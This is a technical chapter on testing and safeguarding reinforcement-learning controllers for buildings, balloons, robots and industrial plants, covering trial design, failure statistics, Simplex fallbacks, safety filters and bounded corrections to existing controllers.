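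The remedy is to compare the controllers separately in mild and hot hours, then weight the results by how common each kind of hour is in a normal season. The 7.6% is also an average of hourly percentages, whereas the electricity bill depends on total use, which falls by 6.3%, from an average of 1,300 kW to 1,218 kW. The total falls by a smaller percentage because hot hours use more power and save a smaller percentage of it.

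Matching hours by load can hide a fault in the learner. Engineers measure a building's load by the heat its water carries back to the plant. If the learner supplies too little cooling, the measured load falls, and those hours are matched with hours when the building needed less cooling. The comparison may then miss the shortfall, so a trial also has to record room temperatures or complaints.

In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on trials in real buildings and judged that 71% had used comparison procedures that could give unreliable savings estimates. In the remaining papers, cost savings across both control methods averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer trials given more weight. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported or discussed the cost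 of installing and maintaining the new controller, which an owner would have to subtract from these savings.

### The two cooling trials

Luo and colleagues tested their learner on a university chiller plant serving several buildings and in a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, in a season between warm and cool weather. The learner and Trane's rules controlled the cooling on alternate days. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation gives each controller every day of the week once a fortnight.

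The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover so that conditions left by one controller would not affect the other's results. They sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers' hourly performance within each combination, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each. The learner saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

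Alternating controllers daily can bias the comparison, because a controller that lets the building warm up late in its day uses less energy and leaves the other controller to remove the heat the next morning, partly in the hours that the analysis drops. Comfort limits restrict this warming but don't prevent it.

The software enforced the 59 constraints on commands, and the learner met the 24 constraints on sensor readings about as often as the rules did. Both controllers broke some limits that the engineers had set too tightly. The savings therefore don't appear to come from greater risk-taking, although compliance rates don't show how far or for how long a controller exceeded a limit.

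The learner beat the rules by the most in cool weather and at low load, and by less when the weather was hot and the load high. Luo and colleagues suggest the margin shrinks because the controller has fewer choices to improve when the machines run near full capacity. The range of weather in the trials gives them confidence about the rest of the year, but a hot summer would probably lower the percentage saved. In the invented example, cutting the share of mild hours from 70% to 30% reduces the saving from 7.6% to 4.4%.

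Savings also grew during the trial. The learner had more data later on, but engineers had also fixed software faults, and autumn weather may have left more room for improvement. The results don't show how much each of these contributed. They also don't show how much of the overall gain came from learning, because the new controller used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run and the learned model to choose the other settings. A third group of days with the new chiller rules and the old settings would have helped to answer that question, but the researchers considered tests of individual components infeasible in the time they had.

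Chance also affects the measured saving. Alternating the controllers for three months gives each one about 45 days. If energy use still varies by 10% from day to day after matching, the standard error of the saving is 10% × √(2/45), or about 2 percentage points. Savings of 9% and 13% at two sites would then be clearly above zero, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Recording data every five minutes doesn't help much, because readings from the same day share most of their causes.

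The savings also cover only the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water reduces the chillers' work, but fans elsewhere in the building may have to move more air to provide the same cooling, so an owner would want to meter those fans too.

The rules took over automatically if the learner exceeded a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Staff at either company could also switch the learner off, and a Trane operator had to switch it back on. These interruptions affect the measured saving because they are most likely in difficult hours. Excluding the hours run by the rules gives the saving while the learner is in control. Counting every hour of the learner's assigned days includes the fallback and gives the saving the owner receives. If the learner saves 10% while in control but the rules run 10% of its assigned hours, the saving over those days is about 9%.

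Without an accurate simulator, Luo and colleagues could not have made a good estimate of these results beforehand. When a model was trained on the repetitive old logs, its predictions often did not depend on the commands.

### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, an Alphabet company, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could steer only by rising or sinking into a different wind. Engineers, including Loon's chief technology officer, Candido, spent years tuning the incumbent controller, StationSeeker. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is Candido's account of how a learned controller replaced it.

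Loon and Google trained the learner on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight and added a separate safety layer. In July 2019, they flew one balloon controlled by the learner above Peru and another nearby controlled by StationSeeker. The learner kept its balloon closer to a device on the ground throughout the test. A test with two balloons is weak evidence, because a small difference in position can put one of them in a better wind.

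In the main test, the learner steered a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, trying to keep them within 50 km of a fixed point. Loon chose a place where StationSeeker was known to perform very well, which made the comparison harder for the learner. The learner still kept its balloons in range more of the time than StationSeeker did, and used less power. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an average time in range of about 55% for the learned controller.

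Both measures improved, so the comparison doesn't require deciding how much power an extra hour in range is worth. The flight paths suggest that part of the gap may have come from StationSeeker aiming for the center when the test rewarded any position within 50 km. StationSeeker headed straight for the target and often overshot it and had to turn back, while the learner drifted within the permitted circle and saved its power for larger corrections.

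Alternating controllers by day would have worked badly here, because if one controller let a balloon drift 200 km away, the other would start the next day at a disadvantage. Using separate balloons avoids this, but matching them by wind would be a mistake, because the controller's whole job is to find good winds. Loon's evidence is a company's report of its own success, although its author had also helped build the losing system. Loon later put the learner into regular service, where Candido reports improvements on almost every measure.

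### A heating trial in which the simulated gain disappeared

A more recent industrial trial had the opposite result. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a test on the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has a gas boiler, two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity, and a tank that stores heat for later use. A learner trained in simulation replaced the supervisory rules and chose a setting for each of these four components every three minutes. The rules took over if the temperature in a second tank, which separates heat production from consumption, left its permitted range.

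Both controllers ran for 90 simulated days and three real ones.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learner, simulated | Rules, real | Learner, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learner cut operating costs by 18%. On the real network, it cost about 4% more to run than the rules and supplied noticeably cooler water. The learner's shortfall nearly quadrupled from simulation to the real network, while the rules' small shortfall barely changed.

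Over a two-day check, the simulator's electricity total was within 6% of the measured total and its gas total within 5%. However, several of the constants that the researchers fitted to the data were at the edge of their allowed range, which suggests an error in the model or the measurements. A model can also reproduce totals for familiar operation and still mispredict what happens when a learner runs the equipment differently. This learner constantly switched the storage tank between charging and discharging and never used the second heat-and-power unit.

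The learner received current energy prices but no forecasts, which Lademann and colleagues give as one reason it failed to exploit price changes. Even a perfect simulator would not have supplied those forecasts. A ceiling calculated with perfect foresight for this network would have included savings that the learner could not have achieved.

The three-day trial was too short to support a firm conclusion. Lademann and colleagues reproduced the same heat demand and operating mode for both controllers but could not give them the same starting conditions. The measured cost of a run leaves out heat already in the tank at the start and includes heat left there at the end. Longer runs reduce this problem, as does putting a price on the change in stored heat. They also divided costs by energy, which made runs of different lengths easier to compare. The trial is still strong evidence against treating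 a simulated saving as a forecast.

### Failures too rare for a trial to find

Trials long enough to measure savings are much too short to measure the rate of serious failures. In each cooling trial, the learner had control for about 45 days, or 1,080 hours. Even if it caused no serious failures, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one per 360 hours, or about 24 a year. For a balloon controller, 3,000 flight hours without a serious failure would give an upper bound of one per 1,000 hours, or about seven in a flight as long as Loon's 312-day record.

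The energy analysis also excludes the hours after a handover, when the plant's state still reflects the previous controller's actions. A safety analysis has to include those hours. With about 45 handovers in each direction, even if none goes badly, the data can only support the claim that fewer than about 7% of handovers in that direction go badly.

Rare failures can cost more than the learner saves. In the invented plant, an average saving of 82 kW is worth about $72,000 a year at 10 cents per kWh. If a serious failure costs $2 million, one extra failure every 28 years cancels that saving. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 84 plant-years without a failure.

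In the cooling trials, the learner also retrained every day on the latest data. Its clean hours therefore came from many slightly different policies, but the simple calculation assumes one fixed policy. Loon trained its controller before flight, so its hours are easier to combine.

Trials can instead count more frequent warning signs, such as the hours spent close to a limit or the number of times control returned to the rules. An increase in either is a good reason to stop the trial. A low count is weaker evidence of safety, because some failures, such as a stuck sensor that keeps showing a normal temperature, may give no warning.

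## Keeping the incumbent as a fallback

Trials are too short to rule out rare failures, so a learner on working equipment needs protection at every step. The incumbent can provide it if it takes over while the plant is still in a state it can manage. Engineers have to decide how late that handover can come. An earlier handover is safer but leaves the learner less room to earn reward.

### The Simplex architecture

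Sha and colleagues' *Simplex architecture* combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simpler verified controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. With a learner as the first controller and the incumbent as the second, each control cycle has four steps:

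1. The learner reads the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The monitor predicts Reach(s, a), the set of all states that the plant could pass through before the next check if it carried out a.
3. If all these states lie in the incumbent's recoverable region R, the plant carries out a.
4. If any of them lies outside R, the incumbent takes over and the plant carries out β(s), the incumbent's own action in state s.

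The learner therefore keeps control only while

Reach(s, a) ⊆ R.

The prediction has to allow for the largest expected disturbances and sensor errors. R also needs separate evidence, because the incumbent's service record may not cover the states that a learner reaches.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines R as the largest forward-invariant set that contains no unsafe states. If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R, where f gives the next state and β(s) is the incumbent's action. The plant stays safe because it starts in R and each step keeps it there, whether the monitor accepts the learner's action or replaces it with the incumbent's. This argument requires no assumptions about the learner, but it does require that the prediction is right and that the incumbent and the monitor both work.

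Checking only whether the learner's predicted path reaches an unsafe state can detect danger too late. A car moving at 20 m/s, 10 m from a wall, would pass such a check for the next 0.1 seconds even though no controller could stop it in time. Looking further ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, because for any fixed horizon there can be a plant whose path to failure is longer, as Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*.

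Phan and colleagues list three ways to carry out the correct test. The monitor can simulate one step if the plant is predictable enough, or compute the full set of reachable states. Engineers can also shrink R in advance by the furthest the state could move in one step, and have the monitor hand over whenever the plant leaves the smaller region. This third method needs almost no computation on the live system, but it rejects every action near the edge of R, including those that would take the plant back towards the middle.

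The fallback also has to keep working when the learner's software fails. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network under Linux and put the monitor and the safe controller in an isolated part of the same chip, with a separate operating system suited to strict deadlines. If the network crashes, responds late or is attacked, the safe controller can still run the machine.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes as hard as it can. The stopping distance from speed v at a constant deceleration b is v²/(2b). If the brakes actually achieve 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m. But engineers may have certified the fallback for only 3 m/s², to allow for wet roads and worn tires, and the monitor then has to allow about 67 m.

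If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 2 m between checks at constant speed. The learner must therefore hand over with about 69 m left. If the monitor used the car's true braking power, the learner could keep driving until 42 m were left. It could have driven those extra 27 m safely, so any reward it loses by handing over early is part of the reward given up for protection.

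The monitor must account for the proposed action as well as the current speed. If the proposed action is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will reach 20.2 m/s by the next check, and the required distance will rise to 70 m. Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer braking distance at the higher speed.

The extra 27 m does not slow the car on a straight, empty road, but where bends limit the view to 60 m, the car must always be able to stop within that distance. The certified figure then limits it to 18.7 m/s, compared with 24 m/s for the true figure, which adds almost two minutes to a 10 km trip.

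The caution is justified on a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², and there the learner loses no reward by following the certificate. On ice, with braking of 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m to stop, so even the cautious certificate is unsafe.

### Returning control and retraining the learner

In the original Simplex design, the verified controller stayed in charge after a takeover until someone switched the other controller back on. If takeovers are common, the other controller loses a lot of working time. If a learner triggered one takeover a week and an operator took eight hours to restore it, the learner would lose about 5% of its working time.

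Phan and colleagues' *Neural Simplex* returns control to the learner automatically and retrains it while the fallback runs the plant. During this time, the learner continues to propose actions, which the plant doesn't carry out. A simulator computes where each proposed action would have led one step later. The learner receives a large penalty if the action would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region, and the normal reward otherwise. The method does not train the learner on the fallback's actions, because the learner would then imitate the fallback and could lose the performance that justified using it.

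The monitor returns control to the learner when another takeover is unlikely to be needed soon. One version of this rule simulates the learner for several steps and checks that it would not trigger another takeover. Another version waits until the plant's state is well inside the recoverable region.

Phan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The rover's fallback braked to a stop, turned to a safe heading and moved off again. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the learner about 71,000 retraining updates. They then ran the learner without a fallback from 1,000 starting points and stopped each run at the first unrecoverable action.

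| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

For a while, retraining made the rover safer but more likely to run out of time. By the end, the rover was both safer and less likely to run out of time, and it had improved more on each measure than it did with three million further samples of ordinary training. This is probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover actually met. However, the obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the results give little evidence of how the rover would do somewhere new.

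In a second simulation, the learner controlled an insulin pump, and the fallback could only switch the pump off. It could not remove insulin already in the body, so it had to take over before blood sugar was on course to fall too low. The learner proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. Its average reward nearly tripled, but Phan and colleagues had deliberately stopped its initial training early, which left a lot of room for improvement.

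### Filters that change single actions

A safety filter can correct one action and let the learner choose the next. Many filters choose the permitted action closest to the one the learner proposed. A barrier function can define which actions are permitted.

In the invented chilled-water loop, the water must stay at or below 12°C, and the building heats it by at most 2°C an hour. With the barrier function used earlier, the cooling rate must be at least 2 − 0.5(12 − T) °C an hour, where T is the water temperature. If the learner proposes 1°C an hour when the water is at 11°C, the filter raises this to 1.5°C an hour, while the incumbent would have used 2°C an hour.

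A Simplex monitor that checks every five minutes would accept the learner's proposal at 11°C, because the water would still be below the limit at the next check. At 11.95°C it would reject the same proposal, and the incumbent would raise the cooling rate to about 2.5. The filter therefore intervenes earlier than the monitor but makes smaller changes. At 11°C the filter blocks an action that is safe for the moment, so it can reduce reward even though its changes are small.

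As Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, the closest permitted action may be a poor choice for a robot's task. If the robot's chosen action would take it straight into an obstacle, the smallest permitted change might leave it standing in front of the obstacle, when a large turn would have taken it around.

Filters also have practical drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that a filter may have to solve an optimization problem in every control period, and that equipment limits can make that problem unsolvable. Some designs avoid both the optimization and the sudden switch by averaging the two controllers' commands. But if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

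### Whether filtering has to cost reward

Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that enforcing safety during training limits what a learner can achieve, and they cite four earlier papers for this common view. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of Ω*, the largest set of states that some policy can keep safe forever.

Suppose a learner trains with this filter in place and comes within ε of the highest reward available there. The theorem states that the actions it actually carries out earn

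V(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε

from every state s in Ω*, where V* is the long-run reward of the best safe policy. The main idea is simple. The filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so the best filtered policy does at least as well as the best safe one. Everything the filter lets through is safe, so the best filtered policy can't do better either.

The theorem requires bounded rewards, an unchanging plant, a perfect filter, and training that starts inside Ω*. A perfect filter may not exist even in ordinary models. If a model allows disturbances of any size, however unlikely, there may be no set of states that the system is certain never to leave.

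Oh and colleagues used two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of standard simulated tasks. In the first, a small car had to reach a target without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the second, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They ran each method five times.

Computing a perfect filter exactly is practical only for up to about six continuous state variables, and these tasks had more than 40 measurements, so two approximate filters were tested. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, which reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback, and accepted the action if the car would end up at a safe stop. There were no violations in either task with this second filter.

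Both filtered learners matched or beat the final reward of an unfiltered learner and of a standard method that limits average violations. On the circle task, the learner with the simulating filter also learned faster, probably because it spent less time on actions that ended at the wall. These results count against the claim that a filter always reduces reward, but they don't show how close any learner came to the best safe policy. The unfiltered learner could in principle have taken the same actions as the filtered one, so its lower reward on the circle task suggests that it hadn't learned the best policy available to it.

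The fallback in these experiments also differed from most incumbents because Oh and colleagues trained it specifically to keep the car safe from as many states as possible. A plant's incumbent is designed to run the plant, and its recoverable region R is usually smaller than Ω*. If a filter accepts every action that keeps the plant in R, the theorem's reasoning still works, but it leads to the best policy that stays in R. More training doesn't recover the reward lost by not using the rest of Ω*. In the invented plant from the first section, such a learner would approach 88 units of energy a day, while the best safe policy uses 85.

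A small example from Miller and colleagues shows how large this loss can be. A machine has two safe positions, and the untrusted controller would earn a reward of 1 at each step by moving it back and forth between them. The safe controller can hold the machine in the first position but would crash it from the second. The recoverable region therefore contains only the first position, so the monitor blocks every move and the total reward is zero. Without crashing, the untrusted controller could have earned 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ, the weight on later rewards, is 0.99.

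The loss is zero if the best safe policy never leaves R. To look for signs of a loss, engineers can record each rejected action and use a simulator to check whether another controller could have kept the plant safe afterwards. If many rejected actions pass this check and would have earned more reward, enlarging R is worth the work.

Corsi and colleagues measured how a filter affected the success rate of simulated robots. They gave the final choice of action to a small neural network, used a verification program with a small rate of error to find the inputs for which that network was safe, and applied the filter only to the remaining inputs. The filter eliminated all violations in four setups. In three of them, the success rate fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance. In the fourth, an indoor navigation task, the filter changed 1.13% of actions, but the success rate fell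 from 80.1% to 68.2%.

Only 2.7% of episodes in that task involved a violation before filtering, so the filter must have made many episodes fail that would have succeeded without it. A low intervention rate is weak evidence that a filter loses little reward, because one changed action at a doorway can make the whole trip fail.

Corsi and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most T · d · μ · Rmax, where T is the number of steps, d measures how heavily the robot's visits concentrate on particular inputs, μ is the uncertified share of the input space, and Rmax is the highest return in an episode. For the indoor task, T was 500, μ was 8.8% and d is at least 1. The limit is therefore at least 44 times the highest possible return, which is too high to be a useful prediction of the loss. It is still a reason to certify as much of the input space as possible.

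The two sets of results are compatible. Oh and colleagues trained their learners with the filter in place, so the learners could adapt to it. Corsi and colleagues added it after training, when the policy could no longer adjust. Training with the filter would probably have recovered some of the lost success, although they did not test this.

### Better switching rules

Miller and colleagues try to recover some of the lost reward by learning when to switch. Their program chooses between the two controllers at each step. It earns reward for using the untrusted one and receives a penalty for entering an unsafe state. For a predictable plant with n states, they prove that a penalty of

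rmax / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

is large enough, where rmax is the highest reward for one step. No run can earn more than rmax/(1 − γ) in total. Dividing by γⁿ keeps the penalty larger than that even if the unsafe state comes late in the run. If the best policy under this penalty has a total reward of zero or more, it is safe, and no other safe switching rule earns more.

With γ = 0.995, the penalty for a realistic plant with 10,000 states is about 10²⁴ times the reward for one step. Miller and colleagues used the length of a run instead of the number of states, which lowers the multiple to about 1,485 for a 400-step run. Their neural network only approximates the best rule, so the proof doesn't directly cover it. They kept only versions that had been safe in evaluation.

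In simulations of cars and aircraft following a leader, the learned rule stayed safe throughout, even from starting positions it had not trained on. It often increased use of the untrusted controller by more than 50% compared with two existing methods. The gains were largest in a cruise-control task, the only one where the existing methods used a true recoverable region. In two of the more complex tasks, one of the existing methods allowed more use of the untrusted controller than the learned rule did.

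The extra freedom comes from relying on the untrusted controller to recover the system from states where the safe controller could not. That is reasonable for a fixed controller whose behavior engineers can simulate. But if the untrusted controller is a learner that keeps retraining, a switching rule that was safe for last week's version may be unsafe for today's.

### Larger recoverable regions

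Engineers can also allow later handovers by proving that the fallback can recover from more situations. They could certify an entirely new controller, but Jäger and colleagues used two versions of an existing path-following controller on a small delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. One version drives at 1 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s, and the slower one can recover from more situations. The monitor accepts an action if either version could recover from the result, so the permitted region is R₁ ∪ R₂.

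Jäger and colleagues also made the region depend on the path ahead, because a single region for all conditions has to work for sharp bends in both directions. They calculated a separate region for each range of curvature in advance, and the monitor combines only those that apply to the next stretch of path. In the braking example, this would be like assuming 5 m/s² whenever the road is known to be dry.

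In 1,000 simulated runs for each setup, the main controller was made to steer the wrong way for three seconds. When a fallback took over, the robot was on average 0.39 m from its path with only the faster fallback and 0.44 m with both. It stayed within 1 m in every run. The main controller therefore had about 12% more room with both fallbacks, but the test didn't measure whether it could use that room to do its job better.

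The advance calculation took about 100 minutes per version of the controller, on a problem with only two state variables. During operation, the monitor took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds.

### Late detection

On the physical robot, predicting one control period ahead was not enough. The simple model behind the certificates left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. With a prediction of 0.05 seconds, the robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 m from its path. With 0.5 seconds, it stayed within the 1 m limit when it had a single fallback, but exceeded the limit three times, by up to 11 cm, when it had both. Only a prediction of 0.75 seconds kept it within the limit in every setup, and it then strayed no more than 0.7 m.

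With a longer lookahead, the monitor switches earlier, which leaves less of the room that a larger region provides. On the gentlest curve with both fallbacks, increasing the lookahead from 0.5 to 0.75 seconds halved the greatest deviation, from 1.04 to 0.52 m. This suggests that model errors reduced the usable room by much more than the second fallback had increased it. Improving the model may therefore be more valuable than adding another fallback.

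Sensors can delay a takeover as well. Half a second of delay at 20 m/s adds 10 m to the distance a car needs. Information about conditions can also be misleading. Jäger and colleagues' robot estimated the curvature of its path from nearby points. It missed the start of sharp bends when it used many points and raised false alarms when it used few.

### Chattering

Chattering is rapid switching between the learner and the fallback at the edge of the permitted region. The learner pushes the plant outward, the fallback brings it back, the learner regains control and the cycle repeats. On a chiller plant, this could mean starting and stopping machines that need to rest between starts.

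The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which sets a stricter condition for the learner to regain control than to keep it. At full speed, the learner driving Phan and colleagues' rover needed at least 0.41 m of clear space after the next move to keep control, but 0.81 m to regain it. After a takeover, the fallback therefore keeps driving when the clear space is between those two distances, even though the learner could have driven safely.

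The right gap depends on the system. In Jäger and colleagues' simulations, changing the condition for returning control made no consistent difference, apparently because the robot was already well inside its recoverable region by then.

A learner that trains with the fallback or filter in place can learn to avoid chattering only if chattering lowers its reward. If the reward includes electricity use but not compressor wear, constant switching may increase the reward. Engineers then need to add a penalty for each compressor start to the reward or limit the number of starts directly.

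### A learner that leans on the fallback

Protection can also keep a learner from learning which of its actions are dangerous. In another simulation, Phan and colleagues trained learners to balance a pole. Whenever a learner proposed an unrecoverable action, the fallback's action replaced it, and the learner trained on the replacement. When tested later on their own, these learners proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Learners penalized for such proposals completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without making any.

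This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem, which covers the learner and its filter as a pair. If the filter always works, a learner that keeps proposing dangerous actions can still earn the best safe reward. A penalty doesn't have to reduce that reward either, since the learner can itself propose the action the filter would substitute. But in practice, a learner that sometimes acts at random may stay further from the edge of the safe region than it needs to.

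No fallback on real equipment is perfect, so frequent takeovers add risk. Suppose the fallback fails in one takeover out of 1,000. A learner that needs it once a month would have a failure about every 83 years, while one that needs it ten times a day would have between three and four a year. Whether the fallback is reliable enough may therefore depend on how often the learner needs it.

Reliance on the filter can also grow when conditions change. In simulated indoor navigation, Corsi and colleagues' robots broke a safety rule in under 3% of episodes without the filter. In a harder version of the task, without an overhead view, a physical robot collided in 28% of trials without the filter and in none of the 18 trials with it. With so few trials, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the collision rate with the filter is below about 15%. The robot reached its goal in 61% of trials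 both with and without the filter.

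## Letting the learner adjust the incumbent's commands

Engineers can run the incumbent in every control cycle, rather than only as a fallback when the plant nears an unsafe state, and let the learner change part of what it does. The learner can choose the incumbent's setpoints, tune its constants, add a correction to its commands or share control with it. The method determines how much reward the learner can earn and how much of the evidence for the incumbent's safety still applies.

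### Choosing setpoints

When a learner only chooses setpoints, as in the two cooling trials, the safety evidence for the existing feedback loops still applies as long as the setpoints and their rates of change stay within the ranges it covers.

In the invented chilled-water loop, the water settles no more than 4°C above the setpoint, which is normally 7°C. The loop therefore stays within its 12°C limit at any setpoint up to 8°C, but a learner that chose 9°C to save power could let the water reach 13°C. Engineers can prevent this by capping the setpoint at 8°C and letting the learner choose any setpoint up to the cap.

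Few real loops are that simple. Many overshoot after each change, because water takes time to travel or the loop has an integral term. If the learner changes the target every few minutes, it may keep the temperature swinging even though each target is safe on its own. Making the learner wait until the loop has settled prevents this. Evidence about separate loops also doesn't cover combinations of their settings. A high chilled-water temperature and a slow pump may each be routine, but together they could leave a building without enough cooling.

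The cost in reward is that the learner can't repair a badly tuned loop or react to disturbances faster than the loop does.

Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning a more limited role. A learner searched for good values of two settings in a simulated industrial process, and the design kept a PID controller. If engineers freeze the values such a search finds, they can test one fixed controller instead of a learner.

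### Tuning the incumbent's gains

The constants Kp, Ki and Kd in a PID controller are its *gains*. According to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, technicians tune them largely by trial and error. A technician raises the proportional gain until the loop starts to oscillate, cuts it to about half that value, and then adjusts the integral gain. But equipment responds more strongly in some operating conditions than in others, so one set of gains may not suit every condition.

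A learner can change the controller's gains as conditions change. In the design that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, each action is a small change to the gains. If a change would take the gains outside the set that keeps the loop stable, software moves them back inside. In one comparison they cite, learners tracked setpoints more accurately than PID controllers with fixed gains. The comparison left out gain scheduling, an older method in which engineers store different gains for different operating conditions, so it doesn't show that the improvement required learning.

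According to the trade article *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (Electronic Design, 2026), this arrangement "preserves existing safety certifications", but that is true only if the certificate covers every gain the learner may choose. The proof for the chilled-water loop assumes a gain of 0.5, though it would also work for any gain of at least 0.4. At 0.4, the controller removes exactly 2°C an hour when the water is at 12°C. *Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning via Physics-Constrained Meta-Learning* (2025) allows a learner to change gains by up to 20% at each step. Two cuts of that size would take the gain from 0.5 to 0.32, and the water could then reach about 13.3°C.

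Increases can be dangerous too, because real loops respond with a delay. The technician's rule leaves the gain at half the value that caused oscillation, so four increases of 20% would push it past that value. Engineers therefore need to limit the total change as well as each step. Some systems are stable with either of two sets of gains but become unstable when a controller switches between them quickly. For these systems, either the stability proof has to cover changing gains or engineers have to set a minimum time between changes.

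*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes a learner that, each day and for each advertising campaign, picks from a fixed list of multipliers on the gains already in use. Engineers evaluated the method in controlled comparisons on live traffic, where a mistake costs money but endangers nobody. On safety-critical equipment, a fixed list would let engineers test every option before the learner used it.

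### Adding a bounded correction

In *residual learning*, the plant receives the sum of two commands:

u = u_b + u_θ.

The incumbent supplies u_b, and the learner supplies the correction u_θ. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), the engineered controller handles the part of a task that conventional methods already do well, and the learner deals with effects such as friction and contact. One reason to keep the correction separate is that changing the deployed controller can disturb a loop that works (*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, 2026).

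*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) starts the learned correction at zero, so the system begins with exactly the certified controller. It also switches the correction off near the target state and constrains each learning update so that the combined controller still stabilizes the system.

Engineers often cap the learner's correction, which limits the reward the learner can reach. Suppose the incumbent sets a valve at 60% open, the best setting is 80%, and the loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and the best one. The incumbent's loss is 20² = 400. With a correction of at most 10 points, the learner can open the valve to 70%, where the loss is 10² = 100. This cuts the loss by 75%, and more training cannot reduce it further. If 80% is safe, the remaining loss of 100 is reward given up for protection.

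The first few points of correction help the most. A 5-point cap would close 44% of the gap, while raising the cap from 10 to 20 points would close only the last 25%. These figures assume that loss grows with the square of distance. If loss were proportional to distance, a 10-point cap would close half of the gap rather than 75%.

The cap also gives up more reward when the best setting changes over time. Suppose the best setting is 70% half of the time and 90% the other half. The incumbent's average loss is then 500, and a 10-point correction reduces it to 200, closing 60% of the gap. The average best setting is still 80%, but the learner now needs a large correction at some times and a small one at others.

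The cap on the learner's correction can safely be as large as the margin in the incumbent's proof. At 12°C, the chilled-water loop removes 2.5°C an hour, while the maximum load adds 2°C an hour. The limit therefore still holds if the learner reduces cooling by up to 0.5°C an hour, but a larger reduction needs a new proof.

Even a correction within this cap can destabilize the loop. Suppose the water has settled under a constant load, and the learner then changes the cooling rate by 0.6°C an hour for every degree of deviation, up to a cap of 0.3°C an hour, in the direction that increases the deviation. The incumbent counteracts only 0.5°C an hour per degree, so small deviations grow until they reach 0.6°C, where the incumbent's response (0.5 × 0.6) equals the cap. The water stays below its limit but no longer returns to its settled temperature. The same kind of drift could make a pole balanced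 on a cart fall before the incumbent overcame the correction.

*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) shows more generally that engineers can add a learned term to a controller and still prove a bound on the tracking error, provided the original controller shrinks tracking errors at an exponential rate. A controller may lack this property even if it has operated without incident.

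*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) uses a stability bound to cap the learner's corrections to a robot arm's commands. The cap is proportional to r², where r is the distance from the target within which the arm should settle, so doubling r allows corrections four times as large. The cap is cautious because the proof accounts for a correction in exactly the wrong direction, while training pushes the correction toward the right one.

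Checking learned corrections for safety can become a burden on complex machines. In earlier work on robot arms with many joints, a safety check on corrections to motor torques was active up to about 70% of the time. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) therefore has the learner set the controller's parameters instead of correcting torques. The permitted choices then form a region with flat sides, which is simpler to work with.

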